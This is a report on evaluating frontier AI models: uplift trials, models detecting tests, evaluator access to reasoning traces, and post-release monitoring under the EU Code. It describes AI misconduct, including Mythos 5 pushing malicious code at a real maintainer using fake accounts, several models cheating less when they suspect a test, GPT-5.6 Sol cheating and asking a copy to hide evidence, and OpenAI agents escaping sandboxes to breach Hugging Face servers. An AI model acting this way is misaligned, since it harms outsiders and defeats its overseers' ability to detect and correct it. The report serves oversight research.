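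Errors can also make a model look less dangerous. In a later AISI test of whether models attack outsiders, Claude Opus 4.8 reached its text-processing limit before the end of the exercise in 153 of 200 runs. The researchers think its attack rate could have been higher in longer runs.

Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A provider can show this by having outsiders repeat the test or by giving the AI Office the materials it used. Single runs often fail this requirement because a model's behaviour varies between runs. In another AISI test that July, Claude Mythos 5 took forbidden actions in nine of 43 runs. A laboratory that ran the test once would have had about a four-in-five chance of seeing no forbidden actions, and two such laboratories could easily have reported opposite results.

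Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. This protects internal validity but prevents most outsiders from reproducing the work. Providers can reduce this conflict by sharing the items confidentially with the AI Office, as the Code suggests.

External validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the test, is the hardest of the three to establish. OpenAI's o3 had matched expert virologists in written tests. Active Site's trial then examined whether models of o3's generation could help beginners do the practical work.

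### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned the novices to the two groups. The study had five laboratory tasks, including the three core ones.

Four of the 77 people with language models and five of the 76 without them completed all the core tasks. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to about 7 points better. This rules out the 15-point improvement that the median forecasters had expected, but not a smaller one.

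Results on the separate tasks suggest that the language models may have helped. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, just short of statistical significance. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If a 1.4-fold gain held at each of three steps, people would complete all three about 2.7 times as often. A trial of this size would have a substantial chance of missing an effect that large, because so few people finish.

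The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. It also shows that a model with an expert-level benchmark score can give novices much less practical help than the score suggests. A likely reason is that the benchmark gives the model a clear description of the problem, whereas novices may not notice that an experiment has gone wrong, or may lack the skill to follow advice they understand.

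The result is much weaker evidence about current models, because developers had already replaced the mid-2025 models in the trial by the time it was published. A provider could use the trial to justify discounting its benchmark scores, but it would be wrong to apply the same discount to a model released in late 2026, or to experts, who can already do the practical work.

### The July 2026 test that reached real people

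Uplift trials measure what people do with a model. As models work alone for longer, testers also need to know what they do without being asked. AISI found this out by accident between 25 and 28 July 2026.

The UK AISI gave several models a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and that the safeguards that normally limit the model's cyber abilities were off. The incident report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, records 19 cases of forbidden action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises.

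In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out whether this was an honest mistake. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated from the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during its long task, then let the model continue from just before the attack. A simulator with no internet connection answered all its commands. The researchers then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was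 a real person who was not part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of these runs, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers questioned it separately, about four statements were enough for it to usually say that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. They then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

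The model's reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It took the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial setting, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. It also treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm this.

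Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a model can give the right answer about an action and then take it anyway, so a provider cannot infer how an agent will behave from its answers to a set of questions about right and wrong.

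The researchers ran eight models through 100 varied, fully simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason in its reasoning trace for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
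| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score but probably do not pose the same risk. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to carry out the attack, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often. Publishing only the percentages would hide the difference in risk.

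### When a model suspects a test

The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also more often raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation matters more, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

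AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes more recent tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The affected 96% of results can still be useful, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and behave exactly as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect, because investigators examine the model's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of how those choices changed, or by how much.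 The objection is fair, because readers who know only the 43% figure cannot correct the other results for the effect of test awareness.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured whether telling a model that it is being tested changes how often it cheats. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempts models to cheat, and some runs began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it guess. But if guessing had the same effect on Fable 5.2 as being told, a test that it always recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of almost five.

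A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it may have attacked partly because it believed that nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting such attacks. While Mythos 5 was attacking real people, it also wrote that its targets were simulated. OpenAI found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work, models expressed a belief that they were in a simulation.

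### Whether tests still separate safer models from riskier ones

The newest models get the best test scores and are also the most likely to suspect that they are being tested. This may be because they behave well mainly when they think someone is watching, in which case tests understate risk and will do so more as models get better at recognising them. But developers could have produced the same pattern by improving both their training and their models' general ability, so the pattern alone cannot show whether tests understate risk.

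Alternatively, varied, realistic tests may still reveal large differences between agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), published by Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

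| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also mentions an August study by Anthropic, which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. That gives some reason to care about cheating on minor tasks, though none of these scenarios resembles an attack on a power grid.

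A range from under 1% to over 60% is far too wide to be chance, and it would help a company choose an agent. But high scores deserve more confidence than low ones because, as with red-teaming, a test can prove a fault but not its absence. Gemini 3.8 Flash did cheat in most of its runs, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean either that it rarely cheats or that it recognises this kind of temptation.

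The two Claude models show how much a low score can depend on the test. They are level in Gray Swan's results, but in the benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concluded that the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 behaves better mainly in situations that look like traps.

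Tests can still identify models that behave badly, and a bad result should count fully even if the model thought the setting was artificial. Tests are much worse at ranking the best models or showing that one of them is safe. When a provider relies on a low rate of bad behaviour, it should also report how often the model suspected a test, and repeat some runs while strengthening or weakening that suspicion. If the rate changes as much as Fable 5.2's did, the provider should base its risk estimate on the higher rate.

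## What access evaluators need, including to reasoning traces

Outside evaluators need to read a model's reasoning to report how often it treats a task as a possible test, but providers often hide that reasoning from users or show them only a summary. Providers also control which version of the model evaluators test, how long they can test it, and what they can learn about its training, and each of these limits prevents evaluators from answering some questions.

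### From the public interface to the company's files

The table runs from the access that any customer has to the access that companies normally reserve for their employees.

| Access | Question it helps to answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary user get from the product? | Nothing that customers cannot already see |
| Higher rate limits | How often does a rare failure happen? | Very little, though the computing costs money |
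| Helpful-only version | Did the model refuse the task, or was it unable to do it? | Hazardous answers, if somebody misuses or steals the account |
| Reasoning traces | Why did the model act as it did? | Worked examples that a rival could train on, and hazardous details |
| Raw output probabilities | How likely is an answer that almost never appears? | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Internal activations | Is the model tracking something it does not write down? | Enough detail to make copying the model easier |
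| Fine-tuning | What could an attacker train the model to do? | Methods for removing safeguards |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | What can an evaluator find with no technical limits on the tests? | The whole model, if a copy leaks |
| Internal documents and staff | Does the company do what its safety case assumes? | Trade secrets, plans and security weaknesses |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides technical access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's input and output text, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds output probabilities, some activations and ordinary fine-tuning, and white-box access covers all of the model's internals. The paper treats information and time separately from technical access, because more of one does not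 make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator with the full training data would still struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) through black-box testing alone.

Rate limits can determine whether a test is possible. The nonprofit METR, which studies what models can do on their own, allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt at each of 170 tasks. One attempt at every task could therefore use 5.4 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, that could take 19 days of continuous running, and a sound result needs several attempts per task. Few evaluators could pay for this themselves. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens.

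Evaluators also need a helpful-only version of the model, because refusals can hide what a model knows. If the public version refuses 95 of 100 questions about making a toxin and answers the other five correctly, it scores 5%, although it may know all 100 answers. Testing the helpful-only version would show how many it knows, but that version is a poor guide to how the released model behaves. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which the model had a goal and could report a false value. The ordinary GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs and the helpful-only version in 93%. With a more strongly worded goal, the figures were 21% and 99%. Evaluators should therefore measure ability on the helpful-only version and tendencies on the version that people will use.

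Raw output probabilities let an evaluator measure replies too rare to show up in a sample. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one. If a harmful reply has to begin with four particular tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.1 in turn, the reply begins that way once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴). An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate the rate directly, but only for wordings they have thought of. Charnock and colleagues note a drawback for the provider, which is that outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture.

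Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. An evaluator can record them while the model writes statements known to be true or false, train a simple classifier to tell the two apart, and then apply it to cases where nobody knows whether the model is being honest. Anthropic's audit also examined its models' internals to find out how often awareness of being tested had shaped their choices. Outsiders would need comparable access to check its figures.

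Fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator supplies, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It matters most when attackers could also fine-tune the model, because the provider either has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. But very few evaluators need a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a provider can offer much of this deeper access through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

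Evaluators need access to the company's documents and staff to learn how it trained the model and uses it internally. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For a separate review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

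### What the Code requires

Appendix 3.4 of the Code entitles evaluation teams to "adequate" access to the model before release. This includes, as appropriate, activations, gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output), raw outputs, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The provider must also supply relevant information, such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), training data and earlier test results. It must give teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, normally at least 20 business days.

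The budget must cover long runs, parallel runs, repeats, and engineers to look for software bugs or refusals that have lowered a score. In principle, all this applies to outside evaluators too.

The weak point is the word "adequate", which is open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues propose reading the Code as describing three standards. Black-box access with minimal information would be best practice and might suit a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would be state of the art and would suit a model with a significant jump in capability. White-box access with comprehensive information would exceed the state of the art and would suit cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. Since the Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, on this reading a provider would find it hard to justify offering only a chat window for a major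 new model. However, the AI Office has not adopted the researchers' interpretation.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, has the same problem. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to METR (2025), its staff contributed to the standard, so the standard reflects the evaluators' side of the argument. Tying access to the claim under test is better than using a fixed list, because testing whether customers can get dangerous answers requires far less access than testing whether the model is hiding an ability. But somebody must still decide how much access is sufficient, and at present the provider usually does.

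Measure 3.5, which applies after release, guarantees evaluators less access. It requires the provider to give them free access to the model, including any helpful-only version, and to the reasoning traces, but does not mention activations, gradients or output probabilities. The provider can grant access through an online interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the parameters, and it may admit fewer evaluators to the more sensitive versions. It does not have to grant any of this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

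The rules on evaluators' tests are also looser after release. The provider may then access, store and analyse the results without permission, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it still needs permission to train on them. One justification for the looser rule is that a provider can't fix a dangerous flaw without looking at the evidence for it.

Samwald and colleagues also require the provider to describe in its Model Report the access and resources it gave to its own evaluators and to outsiders, so the AI Office can see when the outsiders got much less. The Office may also get broader access itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules under which the European Commission's access could extend to weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can access. The AI Act is less specific, mentioning online interfaces and "further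 appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

In practice, evaluators have had well under 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 took two weeks, with interruptions. METR received an early version on 4 November and another on the 7th, which OpenAI confirmed as final on the 11th. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th.

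In a week or two, an evaluator can run tests it already has, but can rarely build new ones or investigate an odd result. Starting earlier would allow more time, but the provider may change the model before release, and the evaluator will then have tested a different version from the one released.

### What a reasoning trace can reveal

Each word a model writes depends on the text before it, so the model can use a reasoning trace as scratch paper to solve problems it could not solve in a single step.

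Suppose a model fails to break into a test server. It may have attacked the wrong machine because it misread the instructions, which the testers should then rewrite. It may have failed on purpose to look harmless, which would cast doubt on all its other scores. Or it may have stopped because it suspected a trap, and might carry on if it met the same server in real use. The score is zero in all three cases, but the trace may show which explanation is right. The UK institute used traces in this way to distinguish the reasons for GPT-5.5's and Claude Opus 5.5's zero scores in its simulated attacks.

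A model's final answer often leaves out such reasons. METR added fake labels to some of GPT-5's tasks, describing the type of test or the behaviour the testers wanted. According to a passage of METR's report that Ivanov quotes, the model refused more often when a label described a test of dangerous cyber abilities or said that refusal was the desired behaviour, but it rarely mentioned this influence in its final output. Ivanov adds that the model's reasoning contained signs that it knew it was being tested. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model was cautious.

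### Two evaluations that used traces

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how access to reasoning traces can both support and limit a conclusion. METR checked whether the model had deliberately done badly, which would have made METR's estimate of its abilities too low. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, 51 using another model as a monitor and 30 by hand. The monitor flagged seven runs, but on inspection all were false alarms.

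METR found no sign that the model had considered underperforming, but called its evidence weak. Only 31 of the transcripts came from its tests of research ability, and 11 of those came from an early version of the model. Even if all 31 were a random sample and the reviewers missed nothing, the model could still have considered underperforming in almost 10% of runs. In an earlier check, the monitor caught only 79% of artificial examples of deliberate underperformance. METR therefore also relied on OpenAI's assurances and on the model's performance being in line with the general trend in AI progress.

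In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version of the model. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

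| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement. A provider that reported only a score could have published 11 hours or 270 hours and defended either. Some of the cheating would have been visible from the model's commands alone, without its reasoning traces. But METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, which, along with incidents that OpenAI shared, gave METR reason to worry about how later models might behave.

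### How far to trust a trace

A trace is text that the model produces, and it may leave out some of the processing behind an answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a clue to the answer to a question, then checking whether the clue changes the model's answer and whether the trace reveals its influence. METR (2025) found that when a clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use. A simple clue can influence an answer without leaving any sign in the trace. Traces are therefore better evidence about elaborate plans than about small biases.

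Models are becoming able to do more complex tasks without writing out their reasoning, however. *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that by 2028 they might pass tasks that take a human 7 minutes. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, that model already manages tasks of about half an hour, which the researchers had expected only by the end of the decade. The UK institute reached a similar figure using mathematics problems alone. Deciding to fail a test takes much less than half an hour of thought, so such a model could do it without writing anything about it, though planning a week of sabotage that way would be far harder.

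Training can also make traces less informative. If a provider penalises a model whenever its trace mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. In both cases the traces would mention cheating less often, so the provider could not tell from them which change the training had produced.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggested that the company's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. METR also credited OpenAI with not training against the reasoning traces. METR said a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal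 evidence. METR concluded that a traditional evaluation before release could never settle these questions, because the answers depend on the company's internal systems and training.

Traces can become hard to read without any attempt at concealment. METR found odd language in the reasoning of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one trace, the model wrote that some programs might be invalid because of "code illusions". A reader can guess the meaning, but a monitor that searches for ordinary words such as "pretend" or "hide" could miss a plan phrased this way.

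### Why providers hold back

Providers worry first about competitors, because a rival with enough reasoning traces could train its own model to imitate the steps from a hard question to an answer. Deep access also reveals design choices, and an evaluator who tests several companies' models may unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another. Providers also worry about security, since a helpful-only version of a model or a list of weaknesses in a safeguard would be valuable to an attacker. Even the reasoning behind a refusal may contain the instructions that the model declined to give. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

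Evaluators answer that a summary or redaction can remove what they are looking for. A summary for customers explains how the model reached its answer, so it need not include a passing remark that the task looks like a test, and it would probably tidy up any odd language. Evaluators would also have to trust the person or model that wrote it.

The providers have good reasons not to publish traces, but those reasons are much weaker for withholding them from a few vetted people. A rival would need many traces to train a model, and an evaluator's contract can forbid sharing any. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened which file.

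An evaluator with full access to the evidence may still be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on the redacted evidence. But much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. Redaction is most harmful in such cases, because readers cannot judge whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently.

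### Ways to share access safely

Evaluators can work on the provider's premises. Six METR employees now do so at Anthropic, using the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement suits reading reasoning traces and documents and conducting interviews, because evaluators can see nearly everything while little leaves the building. It also limits the work to a handful of people, and the provider could watch the tests because it owns the computers. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued in the same article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Other researchers will find it hard to repeat a test that depends on one company's internal tools.

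Secure hardware could protect both providers and evaluators. The provider loads the model and the evaluator loads the test into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer, and only the results they have agreed on come out. Neither can copy what the other loaded, so the provider's weights stay private and the evaluator's questions stay out of the training data. However, Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably. Enclaves also suit scores better than reasoning traces, because somebody has to read a trace to find anything unexpected in it.

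A provider that will not release every trace can offer a random sample. The Code already requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. But if a model deliberately fails in 10% of its runs, five samples have only a 41% chance of including such a run, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 samples. The evaluator should draw the sample, or at least be able to verify that it is random, since a provider that chose the traces could leave out unfavourable ones.

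The least demanding compromise is for the provider to answer questions and attest that the answers are true. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a checklist. OpenAI replied, among other things, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR published a summary of the answers and said it had not verified them.

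A company can attest to matters that no test of the model could reveal, such as how it trained the model. But if the company is honestly mistaken, its attestation will repeat the mistake unless somebody asks further questions. In an earlier review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic discover internal misunderstandings about whether its training methods might make reasoning traces harder to monitor. A simple yes-or-no answer would have passed those misunderstandings on to the public. The AI Office can demand documents, so it could make attestations more reliable by checking a few of them at random against the company's records.

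## Whether monitoring after release can correct a wrong estimate

Evaluators finish most of their work before the public has used the model. A risk estimate made at that point depends on guesses about who will use the model, what they will try to do with it, and how successful they will be. Monitoring after release lets the provider replace some of those guesses with observations.

### What a provider can observe

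Integration and usage data show which products contain the model, how many people use it and what they ask it to do. These data help correct the estimated numbers of actors and attempts in the formula for expected damage. If a provider expected four accounts a year to seek help with a pathogen but counts 40 in the first month, it has to raise its estimate.

Application-level data describe how the model performs inside one product. If a hospital uses the model to sort patients' messages, the software supplier can record how often it makes mistakes, which tools it uses and how often staff overrule it. These data are good evidence about the model's propensities, but the software supplier usually holds them, not the model's provider.

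Evidence of impacts and incidents is the most direct evidence of harm, because it concerns the harm itself, such as stolen money or encrypted records. Victims, insurers and the police hold most of it, and they often cannot tell whether AI played a part. A provider therefore sees less of this evidence than of any other kind.

Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods of monitoring. A provider must take them into account but need not use them all. One is privacy-preserving analysis of the model's logs. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software groups similar conversations, and a model instructed to leave out private details summarizes each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the remaining summaries for personal information.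 Staff can then study the groups without reading the conversations themselves.

Anthropic used Clio to sort a million conversations by topic. More than 10% concerned web and mobile app development, over 7% education and nearly 6% business strategy. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts that wrote spam for search engines with similar prompts, a pattern that no single conversation would have shown, and to find errors in its safety classifiers, which had flagged harmless talk about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

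The privacy protections make such a system poor at detecting rare catastrophes. One person's conversation about planning an attack with a virus does not form a group, so Clio would probably discard it or merge it with ordinary questions about biology.

Abuse investigators look for that one person. When a classifier flags a conversation, they examine the account and others that share its payment details or habits. The number of false alarms makes this difficult. Suppose three conversations in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches all three but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Investigators then have about 1,000 false alarms to clear for every three real cases.

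Other methods use evidence from outside the company. Bug bounties, which pay people who find faults, can show that a safeguard fails but not how often criminals exploit the failure. User reports are cheap to collect and reveal unexpected behaviour, but criminals who get the help they want won't report it. Monitoring public forums, software repositories and known malware can reveal a new jailbreak soon after somebody shares it. This is also one of the few methods that work for models people run on their own computers, but it misses careful attackers who don't post, and sellers of criminal tools exaggerate what their tools can do.

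### How little silence proves

Suppose a provider monitors one million conversations and finds no case of a dangerous behaviour. By the 3/*n* rule used for clean test runs, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per million. But at that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 3,000 cases.

This calculation assumes that the monitoring catches every case. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (1,000,000 × *s*).

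| Share of cases caught | Upper bound per million conversations | Cases this allows in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 6 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 30 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 300,000 |

A provider can estimate *s* by planting artificial cases in the logs and counting how many its monitors find. But real attackers disguise their requests, split them between accounts or word them innocently, so the true share is probably lower than the share of planted cases the monitors find. The bound also stops applying once someone publishes a working jailbreak.

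Monitoring after release provides much weaker evidence about catastrophes. If they occur at random at a constant rate, one year without any gives a 95% upper bound of about three per year. Lowering that bound to one per century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, which is longer than any model stays on the market.

A year in which the harm doesn't occur does little to settle a disagreement about its probability. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 10%. The first expected a year without the harm with 99.9% probability, and the second with 90%. After such a year, someone who had thought the two experts equally likely to be right should lower the second's chance of being right only from 50% to about 47%.

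Monitoring is much more useful for the steps that come before a catastrophe than for the catastrophe itself. Attempts to get past a safeguard, partial successes and near misses happen often enough to be counted, and each corresponds to a quantity in the risk model. If one attempt in 50 gets through a safeguard that the provider had rated at one in 1,000, the provider can raise its estimate twentyfold without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

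### From a finding back to the analysis

In its Model Report, a provider must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. These conditions are most useful when monitoring can check them. Suppose the provider assumes that fewer than ten accounts a month get past the biology classifier. The monitoring team can then count those accounts and raise the alarm if the number reaches ten in a month.

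A provider must repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report when it has good reason to think that something has undermined this case, for example because:

- one of the stated conditions has come true;
- the model's capabilities, tools or uses have changed materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new research has cast serious doubt on the original tests.

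A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish this work before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. A provider must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. One exception applies if it will release a more capable model within a month, so a provider that releases models quickly may skip the update even though customers still use the older model.

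If the risk is no longer acceptable, the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The European Commission can also impose these measures itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets a reporting deadline for each of these harms and another for cybersecurity breaches.

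| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must cover what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. A provider must report even if it only suspects that its model was responsible, as long as the suspicion is reasonably likely to be correct.

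The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the day of the harm. This is fair to a company that could not have known. But weak monitoring delays the report, and if the provider never notices the involvement, the deadline never starts.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of monitoring so far happened inside a company and is described in a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The agents involved ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

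On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not find a file left a note asking other agents for it in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the agents' isolated test environments. Other agents found such notes and began to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, some had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

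On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and to the message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory, and the next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew of and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not know how significant the message board was.

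By 9 July the agents had regained internet access through another unknown flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to ExploitGym, and on 10 July one of them shared 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found in public data. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

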